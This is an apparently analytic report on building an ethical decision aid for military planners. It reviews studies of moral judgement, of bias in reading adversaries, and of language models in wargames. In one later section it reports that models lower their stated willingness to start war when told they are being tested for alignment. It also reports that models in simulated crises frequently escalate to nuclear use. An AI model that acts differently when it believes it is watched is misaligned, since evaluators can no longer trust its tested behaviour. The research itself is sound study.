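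The cases were versions of the trolley problem. In "Switch", a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In "Push", the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Those who read Switch first rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average (mildly good). Those who read Switch after Push, or after a version with a trapdoor, rated it 4.2 (mildly bad).

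Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. This was also true of philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems and of those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. A forced 15-second pause, with instructions to consider other versions of the case, roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the shift.

Wording had an even larger effect. Some participants read that a disease would kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options worded as deaths. Each participant also answered a similar problem about a nuclear accident, worded the opposite way. In the first problem they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded as deaths, compared with 32 per cent when they were worded as lives saved. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested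 that this could be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem, but people's second answers moved towards their first. They also cite a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this kind of framing effect than college students.

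Abstract principles may be steadier than judgements about cases. In 2012, the order of the cases also changed the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect, from 62 per cent in one order to 46 per cent in the other. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2015 experiment, the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, with no detectable difference. This is somewhat reassuring for a design in which the commander enters principles, although the people in the Swedish park defended reversed principles as readily as reversed opinions on current affairs.

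A staff could well change what the commander thinks is right by briefing the shelling plan first, or by reporting that 180 soldiers would survive rather than that 20 would die. An aid that learns values from a questionnaire has the same weakness, so whoever writes the questionnaire gains some influence over the answers.

### Consistent choices between soldiers and civilians

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence, from a dilemma about war, that people have moral weights for an aid to find despite these effects of order and wording.

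In a hypothetical dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B but can end the war sooner by bombing B's civilians. In one version, fighting on without bombing will kill 6 million soldiers, while killing 4 million civilians will bring immediate surrender and spare almost all the soldiers. Between these extremes, killing four civilians saves about six soldiers. Participants choose the mix they feel is morally right. Most of these options would be unlawful, but the dilemma measures how people trade one group's lives against another's.

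The 1,745 participants, all US adults recruited online, each answered 21 scenarios twice. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed varied from 1.17 to 7. In the baseline framing, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other framing, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Earlier dilemmas had forced people to pick an extreme. Here, 71 per cent chose a compromise at least once, sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers. They also sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a US field study, reports a similar pattern among cadets. In an adapted version of the dilemmas, 61 per cent chose a compromise, though about half of them changed their answer after advice.

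Guzmán and colleagues tested for consistency with a rule from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who picks option X when Y is available should not later pick Y in a way that implies it was better than X, whether directly or through a chain of other choices. Across 21 scenarios, a person could break the rule up to 152 times. Simulated participants who answered at random broke it a median of 61 times. In the baseline framing, 71 per cent of real participants never broke it. Among those who chose compromises, the figure was 59 per cent. It would be very hard to be this consistent by remembering and checking one's earlier answers.

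The researchers then fitted a formula to the average answers:

Value = α^(1/σ) × *c*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × *s*^((σ−1)/σ)

*c* and *s* are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how strongly people respond to the rate of exchange. Since σ was close to 2 in every framing, the formula is roughly √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*). This simpler formula gives the following choices for the version with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians.

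| Framing | α | Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The square roots matter for the design of an aid because a score that subtracts a fixed number of points for each death, like the one used earlier for plans A and B, would almost always favour one of the extremes in this dilemma. Such a score cannot represent a person who compromises, because for that person each further civilian death weighs more than the last. An aid that estimated a single *a* from such a person's choices would get a different value in each scenario, and might report a contradiction in the choices when only its formula was wrong. However, the dilemma involves millions of deaths, and the same curve may not hold for the tens of deaths in a brigade's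 plan.

When the framing changed, 78 per cent of participants changed some of their judgements. This differs from an order effect because many people would defend consent as a reason for judging differently. The changes were also mostly consistent with that reason, as 69 per cent of participants never chose to kill more of a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people's values last. Participants answered everything in one session of about 15 minutes, and nobody retested them. Guzmán and colleagues themselves think the mind builds its weights anew for each situation and then discards them. Nobody asked the participants to state their weights either, so they may have chosen consistently without being able to describe the weights they used. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose rival theory the paper attacks, answered that his theory does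 allow for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond in *Reply to Greene* that it cannot explain consistent compromises. The dispute is about the mental process, so a decision aid could use people's choices whichever side is right. It would do better to offer commanders a series of graded choices than to ask them for a number.

### Knowing what is right and doing something else

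The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues studied people who can say what is fair but avoid doing it. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), participants divided two tasks, one with a reward and one dull, between themselves and another person. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In a second study, the experimenters suggested tossing a coin. Ten of 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten got the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%.

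Ten people is a tiny sample, but larger experiments had similar results. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) ran three online versions with a total of 1,151 participants, who divided a 5-minute task and a 20-minute task between themselves and another person. Of those who chose to toss a coin, 68, 88 and 69 per cent took the short task, when a fair coin would have given it to about half. If everyone who won the toss kept the short task, then 37, 76 and 39 per cent of those who lost must have ignored the result. Dong and colleagues also led some participants to feel morally superior to others. These participants were less likely to take the short task openly, especially if they identified strongly with moral values, but they were no less likely to cheat once they had chosen the coin.

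Researchers disagree about whether moral hypocrites deceive themselves. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) argue that people can feel moral by avoiding any comparison between what they did and their own standards. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014) reports three studies with 256 participants, which suggest that people knowingly pretend to be moral. Participants would let a coin decide a payment only if they could fudge the result.

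*Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* repeated an influential 2007 study with 610 people and did not reproduce its finding that people excuse a selfish act more readily when a member of their own group commits it. The replication did find some favouritism towards the participants' own group. Designers who want to measure loyalty to one's own unit should be careful about relying on the 2007 result.

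A plan's forecasts give a commander something very like a private coin, because few outsiders can check them.

### The bias blind spot

An aid could point out a commander's bias, but the commander would have to believe the warning for it to help. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral terms such as "tendency". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. When 30 students in a later class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). A survey of 76 airport travellers gave a similar result.

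Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated these surveys with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and found the same gap, with a combined size of one standard deviation. Pronin and colleagues had found no such gap for shortcomings that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, but the larger samples showed a small one.

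The replication also tested whether a warning helps. Participants first compared their own character with the average person's, then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. In the largest sample, 82 per cent still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. They cannot all have been right, although some must have been, since many people are more considerate than average.

If an aid reports that a commander's choices favour their own troops over civilians more than their guidance does, the commander is therefore likely to deny it. They may agree that such a bias is common and readily recognise it in other commanders. Two of their own decisions shown side by side would be harder to dismiss than a statement that they are biased.

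### Surveys of soldiers and interviews with officers

The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

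These answers depart from the Army's stated values, but many respondents may have been reporting their own values honestly. A soldier who writes on an anonymous form that civilians do not deserve respect shows no lack of self-knowledge. A more relevant finding is that 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, although most had received ethics training. A decision aid might help in such situations if there is still time to plan.

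In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College describe a failure closer to the one Batson found. The Army demands more training and reporting than units have time for. An earlier study counted 297 days of mandatory training for 256 available days. Units could not comply, yet officers regularly certified that they had. In interviews, many first insisted that they did not lie, then described signing for training that never took place. They called it "checking the box" or "pencil whipping". Wong and Gerras attribute this to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and see only the administrative side.

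An officer might sincerely tell a decision aid that honesty comes first, and then give it a false readiness report. The aid's forecasts would then be wrong too, since a plan's chance of success depends on whether the troops actually did the reported training.

Neither source can show how common each failure is among the people who plan operations. The survey covered troops in combat units, most of them junior, and did not compare anyone's stated values with a record of their conduct. Its questions about mistreatment relied on people to report their own misconduct, so the true rate may be higher. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so their interviews show that the practice was widely known but not what share of officers took part. Interviews also cannot establish whether an officer who says "I never thought of it as lying" is describing what they thought at the time or excusing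 what they did.

### Training people to know themselves

Training can reduce some biases. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded video games through its Sirius programme to teach analysts about their own biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared playing these games, which gave participants practice and personal feedback, with watching an instructional video. The games reduced measured bias by at least 30 per cent immediately and by more than 20 per cent two or three months later, and the videos had a smaller effect. The bias blind spot was among the biases that improved. In a later field test by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), 290 graduate students worked on a business case without knowing it was connected to their training. Those who had already played a game were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that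 confirmed their first hypothesis.

These results are encouraging, and they fit Schwitzgebel and Cushman's suggestion that feedback may work where expertise and reflection do not. But feedback needs a right answer, so although a game can show players that they ignored the evidence against a theory, it cannot show a commander that the correct value of *a* is 1.1.

A training program could still give officers feedback on their consistency. It might present the same river crossing in March and again in May, with the plans in the opposite order and the casualties expressed as survivors, then show the officer both answers. It could also ask the officer to state a weight, infer another from 20 graded choices, and have the officer explain the gap. Language models could write such cases cheaply and ask good follow-up questions.

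A proper trial could not rely only on officers' reports that they understand themselves better, because the people in the Swedish park would probably have said the same. It could randomly assign officers to the AI system or an ordinary seminar, have both groups write down their priorities, and compare those priorities with the choices they make without help a month later. It should also check whether different versions of the system lead similar officers to different values, since a persuasive system could make officers more consistent by steering them all toward the same values.

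### Telling the three failures apart

The commander in the earlier example states an *a* of 1.1, but their past choices imply 0.9. If the commander has settled values but describes them badly, the choices are the better guide and the aid should use 0.9. If the commander knows their values but fails to act on them, the statement is the better guide, and an aid that learned from the choices would recommend repeating those failures. If the commander has no settled value, both numbers result from how the questions and options happened to be ordered and worded. Averaging them would give 1.0, which looks precise but is a value the commander has never held.

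No amount of data on past plans can separate these cases, but a few extra questions might. The aid could first repeat some choices, reordered and reworded. If the answers change a lot, the value is unstable, and the aid should report which plan wins across the whole range instead of picking one number. If the answers stay about the same, the aid could offer similar choices in which the commander has nothing to gain, such as a crossing by another country's army. If the commander acts on an *a* of 1.1 there, but on 0.9 when their own career and soldiers are at stake, they probably know their values well enough. If they act on 0.9 in both, they have probably misdescribed their values.

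The second comparison is imperfect, because commanders have a duty to their own soldiers and may be right to give them extra weight. It also works only if the commander answers honestly, and one who suspects that a superior will read the results has reason not to. An aid can do most to correct misdescription, since its user would want to know about it. Instability calls for an aid that reports when it has no answer. Preventing hypocrisy depends less on the aid's questions than on who controls the estimates, because the cheating in Batson's experiment depended on the participants tossing the coin themselves.

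## Studies and wargames on reading adversaries and partners

Robinson's Ethical Assistant would need to model every other party's values as well as the commander's. Its designers would have to build its models of the other parties largely from what people already believe about one another. Psychologists have measured several errors in such beliefs. Researchers have also recently run wargames with language models as the players, which gives some idea of whether software makes the same errors.

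### Opponents who seem too similar or too hostile

Mirror-imaging leads people to see opponents as too much like themselves. In September 1962, when the first Soviet missiles had already reached Cuba, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there, partly because the move looked too risky to make sense.

People also make the opposite mistake and assume that their opponents act from worse motives than their own. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on both sides of two conflicts to rate how much each side fights out of love for its own members and how much out of hatred of the other side.

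| Participants | Own side: love | Own side: hatred | Other side: love | Other side: hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

The American study used different questions, so its figures can be compared only with each other. All three groups thought that love motivated their own side more than hatred did, and that the reverse was true of their opponents. The Palestinians rated the two motives nearly equally for their own side, perhaps because a weaker group finds it more acceptable to express anger. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, since they had no measure of anyone's real motives. Some participants may have been too generous to their own side and others too harsh on the enemy.

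In a survey of another 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred than to love were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the belief accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. In the last experiment, 331 American partisans rated the opposing party, and some were offered money for accuracy. Those not offered money rated the party's hatred at 5.27 and its love for its own side at 3.89, while those offered money gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70. The offer may have made people think harder, or guess which answer would earn the reward. Those offered money were also slightly more optimistic about a resolution, which suggests that some of the change was genuine.

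Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that American partisans who felt more threatened by the other party took a more negative view of its motives, while their view of their own party stayed the same. The pattern appeared in two samples of more than 600 partisans, and again when 500 people from the second sample answered three months later. Planners facing a real enemy presumably feel more threatened than online survey respondents, but the study cannot show whether threat causes the more negative view or results from it.

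The two mistakes need opposite corrections. A staff that expects the defenders to withdraw because it would do so itself needs a reminder that the defenders are different from it. If it instead expects them to fight for every house out of hatred, it needs a reminder that they may be protecting their families, and might leave if their families could leave too. An aid that warned only against mirror-imaging could make the second forecast worse.

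### Offers that increase opposition

An aid that assumes adversaries weigh costs against benefits will predict that a better offer makes agreement more likely. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested that prediction with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed the compromises described to them, but some treated the issue as a sacred value, meaning they rejected any trade, however much their people would gain. Forty-six per cent of the settlers held this view about giving up land, and 54 per cent of the students held it about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

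The researchers randomly gave participants one of three versions of each hypothetical peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to students, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added a payment of $1,000 a year for ten years to every Palestinian family. The third offered no money, but Israel would formally give up what it regards as its sacred right to the West Bank.

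Extra benefits made people without a sacred value at stake less angry and less supportive of violence, as expected, but made people with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of it. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with a sacred value. They cut the odds of intense anger or disgust among these students roughly in half, and the odds of strong support for a violent response among settlers by three quarters. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

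The participants answered survey questions about hypothetical deals, and leaders in real negotiations may behave differently. The participants also all came from one conflict, although Atran (Library of Social Science, 2016) reports related findings among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

Suppose the staff at the river crossing offers a payment to every defender who leaves. If the town contains a shrine that the defenders have sworn to protect, a bigger payment could make them less likely to go. An aid that assumed they would trade territory for money at a fixed rate would predict the opposite. It should treat some of the defenders' commitments as limits that no payment can outweigh, like the legal limits on the commander's own plans. It should also allow for symbolic gestures, such as a public promise that no soldier will enter the shrine.

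### Do common biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon argue in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that errors in reading opponents tend to favor hawkish views. They examine seven biases known from general psychology and conclude that together these make a hawk's advice more persuasive than it deserves to be.

One of the seven is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and neglect their circumstances. In an experiment by Jones and Harris, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro inferred that the writers believed what they wrote, even when they knew the positions had been assigned. In a crisis, a rival's threat looks like proof of a hostile character, while a concession looks forced. This pattern appeared in interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries. Another of the seven is reactive devaluation, in which people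 think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

Thinking longer about an adversary does not necessarily help in judging their intentions. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment in which people spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of other players in a computer game, and became more suspicious of them. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy in a planning wargame has to do something similar for hours.

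Kahneman and Renshon's argument caused some controversy when they first published it in 2007, and it has clear limits. Most of the underlying experiments did not involve conflict. They accept that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiation as well as war. They also acknowledge that European politicians of the 1930s should have paid more attention to Hitler's character and less to Germany's circumstances. In one wargame they cite, players who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, but the effect was statistically significant only for men.

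Adding the biases together is also a problem. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, is on the list because it makes concessions painful, but it could equally discourage a government from risking a tolerable peace. Nobody has measured how strong each bias is inside a real cabinet, so the list justifies asking a staff to argue the dove's case, but not building an aid that marks down every hawkish forecast by a fixed amount.

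### How sure officials are

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that military and civilian officials were overconfident, although some scholars expect them to err on the side of caution because their professions discourage analytical risks. He collected more than 60,000 probability judgements, mostly about current facts, from nearly 2,000 officials at four defence colleges and schools. Statements that the officials rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true 57 per cent of the time. When the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

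Friedman scored the officials by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than 0.250. The officials knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A two-minute briefing on overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than always answering 50 per cent.

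The officials also tended to believe whichever claim they were asked about. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. An aid could easily check for this bias by asking one planner how likely the defenders are to withdraw and another how likely they are to stay.

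The officials answered quickly, and careful staff work may produce better numbers. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes which found that 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. An aid that takes its probabilities from reviewed intelligence could therefore start with better estimates than one that asks a colonel for a percentage. In the earlier numerical example, moving both plans' chances of success halfway towards 50 per cent would lower the threshold for *a* from 1 to 0.75, so plan B would win under both the commander's stated and revealed values. Casualty estimates may be just as overconfident, and correcting them could change the result again.

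### Misjudging partners

Allies misread each other too. In 1956, Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt and expected the United States to tolerate it. Washington put financial pressure on Britain instead, and the operation stopped within days.

Waytz et al. and Ginges et al. studied opponents, so their findings may not apply to partners. Kahneman and Renshon mention Stephen Van Evera's argument that leaders overestimate the loyalty and abilities of key allies, but this does not establish how often or by how much. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) is more closely related to the subject. It simulates a dispute over Greenland, with eight language models playing six roles, and compares their behaviour with that of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Many of those disputes were between rivals, so they are an uncertain guide to how allies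 treat each other.

None of this work measures how well officers predict a partner's caveats, its red lines or how much civilian harm it will tolerate. A test would be fairly easy to run. The NATO Defense College, one of the institutions in Friedman's study, draws students from dozens of countries. Officers there could say whether their own government would let its artillery fire on a town if the staff expected ten civilian deaths. Officers from other countries would try to predict their answers.

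Planners can also ask an ally, which they can rarely do with an enemy. An aid would often help more by pointing out that a plan depends on an unconfirmed assumption about a partner than by trying to predict the partner's answer. But a government may not know how much harm it will accept until it sees how its voters react.

### Language models as wargame players

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented countries while another model generated the consequences of their actions. The models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. Even in a scenario that began without a conflict, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that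 models may learn to escalate from academic writing, which analyses how countries escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The expert and simulated teams broadly agreed with each other but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the simulated experts got along implausibly well. This is a serious defect for planning, since a staff argues about courses of action partly to expose bad assumptions.

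*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six more recent models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices resembled people's in the first rounds but diverged later. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and included little reasoning about how to outmaneuver an opponent. A staff that used such a model to play the enemy might rehearse against an opponent more reasonable than the real one.

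These experiments mainly show how models act when they make the decisions, but planners need to know whether a model can predict what someone else will do. Suppose an aid reports that the defenders will withdraw once surrounded. It may have predicted their behaviour correctly, repeated what journalists have written about that army, or drawn on the staff's own briefing note, which called the defenders demoralised. The report would look the same in all three cases, so each possibility needs its own test.

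### Predicting an opponent's next move

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how well AI models predict an opponent's actions. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, so Payne could compare each forecast with what the opponent did.

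Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression.

The forecasts failed badly in some games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline by escalating sharply. Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of one 12-turn game. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, but still forecast a milder move.

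The models had relied on their opponent's record, which is sensible until the opponent's situation changes. Defenders who gave up three earlier positions may hold the fourth because it is the last one before their capital. In that case, an aid that learned from the first three retreats would wrongly predict another, and with more confidence than in its earlier forecasts.

Payne also found something close to mirror-imaging, which the paper calls projection. Once a game had reached the nuclear level, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2, whose reasoning favoured consistency, attributed this to Claude's poor judgement of its own behaviour and did not consider that it might be deliberate. Such projection occurred only occasionally, but it shows that replacing a human analyst with a model does not necessarily remove the error.

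No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A staff that wargamed against these models would hardly ever see an enemy back down, and might reject a plan that relied on pressuring the enemy and leaving it a face-saving way out. The models were far more warlike than Solopova and colleagues' results would suggest, so the design of the game probably matters a great deal. The opponents in Payne's games were also models, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting a human commander.

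### Imitating what people have written about a state

One way to detect imitation is to change only the country's name in a scenario. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and each model answered every version of every scenario five times. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States.

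An earlier CSIS project, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two benchmarks tested different models on different decisions, which may explain why the United States looks comparatively aggressive in one and restrained in the other. A planner who knew only one of the results could easily misjudge how models' advice differs by country.

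Answers that differ by country may reflect the countries' actual policies, which a human analyst would also consider, rather than prejudice. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues checked by hand, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Yet governments publish doctrine partly to influence their enemies. A model trained on public texts learns what a state wants others to believe and what its critics say about it, and neither reliably predicts what the state will do. The language a model reasons in can also change its advice, even though the adversary's intentions stay the same. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

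The models were also inconsistent. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff that asked only once might therefore see a nuclear threat that would not appear in a second run. Running the prompt many times would reveal the inconsistency, but if a model playing an adversary chose a nuclear threat in three runs out of ten, that would not mean the real government had a 30 per cent chance of making one.

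### Repeating the user's framing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. To test framing, Chupilkin kept the facts the same but began half the prompts with one added sentence, which told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models.

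Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian casualties had the largest effect on the other three. Adding the sentence raised that three to 12, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. The relative weight on civilian casualties rose only slightly on average, and the true change could have been zero.

This is a problem for an ethical decision aid because its prompts would have to mention values. Its advice could appear to reflect a commander's concern for civilians when the aid had mostly stopped taking into account whether the plan would work. If the same model then played the enemy in the same session, the mention of values might make that enemy more peaceful too, and the staff would underestimate the resistance. Chupilkin did not test this, but developers could easily do so by running the enemy's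 part with and without the ethical instructions.

More alarming language can have the opposite effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When the example was a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The other five did not change significantly.

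A user's framing can also leave things out. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, in which army strategists in training used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, while planning a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students never considered it, and the system did not raise it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. A single omission by a model from 2024 is weak evidence for that, and a tendency to stay within the user's framing would explain the omission just as well. Asking the system what else China might want from the crisis would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

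The machine can also influence the staff. In another exercise at the college later that month, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on and got one that ignored its resource limits. The players noticed the flaw 30 minutes into the game, but one still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. But if an aid absorbs a staff's assumption and returns it as a recommendation, the staff may mistake its own guess for independent confirmation.

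### Why wargames rarely show who was right

If the defenders withdraw in a staff's wargame, the staff learns only what the umpire and the officer playing the defenders believe the real defenders would do. If a language model replaces the officer or the umpire, the game reflects the model's output instead of that person's beliefs, but it still includes no input from the real defenders.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a right answer. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, but a model that matches experts may share their mistakes, and Friedman's results give little reason to treat officials' quick judgements as a standard. Jensen and colleagues made no human comparison because they considered expert disagreement too wide for a small panel to settle, and they warn that their results compare models only with one another.

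Simulations of past wars can be checked against known outcomes, but language models have been trained on accounts of those wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that used language models to simulate conflicts including the two world wars. A model that correctly has Germany invade Belgium in 1914 may be repeating its training data. A fairer test would use crises that began after the model's training ended and record its forecasts before the outcome was known.

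Fixed lists of options can also mislead. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The main test had offered only cooperation or refusal, so models may have refused in some cases where they would otherwise have proposed cooperation with conditions.

Real operations provide better evidence, but there are few of them. Friedman points out that a general who predicts a 70 per cent chance of victory and loses may have been wrong or merely unlucky. It would take roughly 40 independent forecasts of 75 per cent to tell whether a planner's predictions come true 75 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent. The staff also never learns what would have happened under the plan it rejected.

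No brigade will attack 40 defended river crossings, so an aid could instead record smaller forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, such as whether a neighbouring state will close its border by Friday or whether a partner's parliament will extend its troops' mandate. Several hundred of these would show whether the staff or the model is better at predicting what other parties will do in ordinary conditions. They would show much less about rare moments of desperation, such as the deadlines in Payne's games, when a wrong forecast does the most damage.

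## Tests of AI built to match a person's values

To test whether an aid weighs lives as its commander would, researchers can only compare its choices with the commander's own. DARPA's In the Moment programme compares AI choices with people's in this way for life-and-death decisions. Later events can't show whether the aid matches the commander, though they can eventually show whether a forecast, such as one about a border closure, was correct.

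According to DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), the programme aims to develop algorithms that people trust to decide independently, particularly in battlefield triage, where medics choose whom to treat first. An ethical decision aid would only advise, but it would need much the same technology to learn the commander's values.

### From a dilemma to an alignment score

The researchers write dilemmas on which experts disagree. A medic might have to choose between two casualties with similar injuries, one of them from the medic's own unit. Participants answer a series of these, and the researchers infer each person's decision-maker attributes from the answers. Engineers then steer an AI system towards a chosen profile and have it answer dilemmas too. An alignment score measures how closely the two sets of answers match. Finally, participants read the decisions of several unnamed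 decision-makers, rate how much they trust each one, and say whether they would delegate to it.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe one way to calculate the score. Because nobody decides the same way every time, they represent an attribute as a spread of answers instead of a single number. They compare the person's spread with the system's using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

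Divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

*p* is the share of the person's answers at each level of the attribute, *q* is the share of the system's answers at that level, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80 per cent of dilemmas and a system does so in 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.03. If the system does so in only 20 per cent, it is about 0.28.

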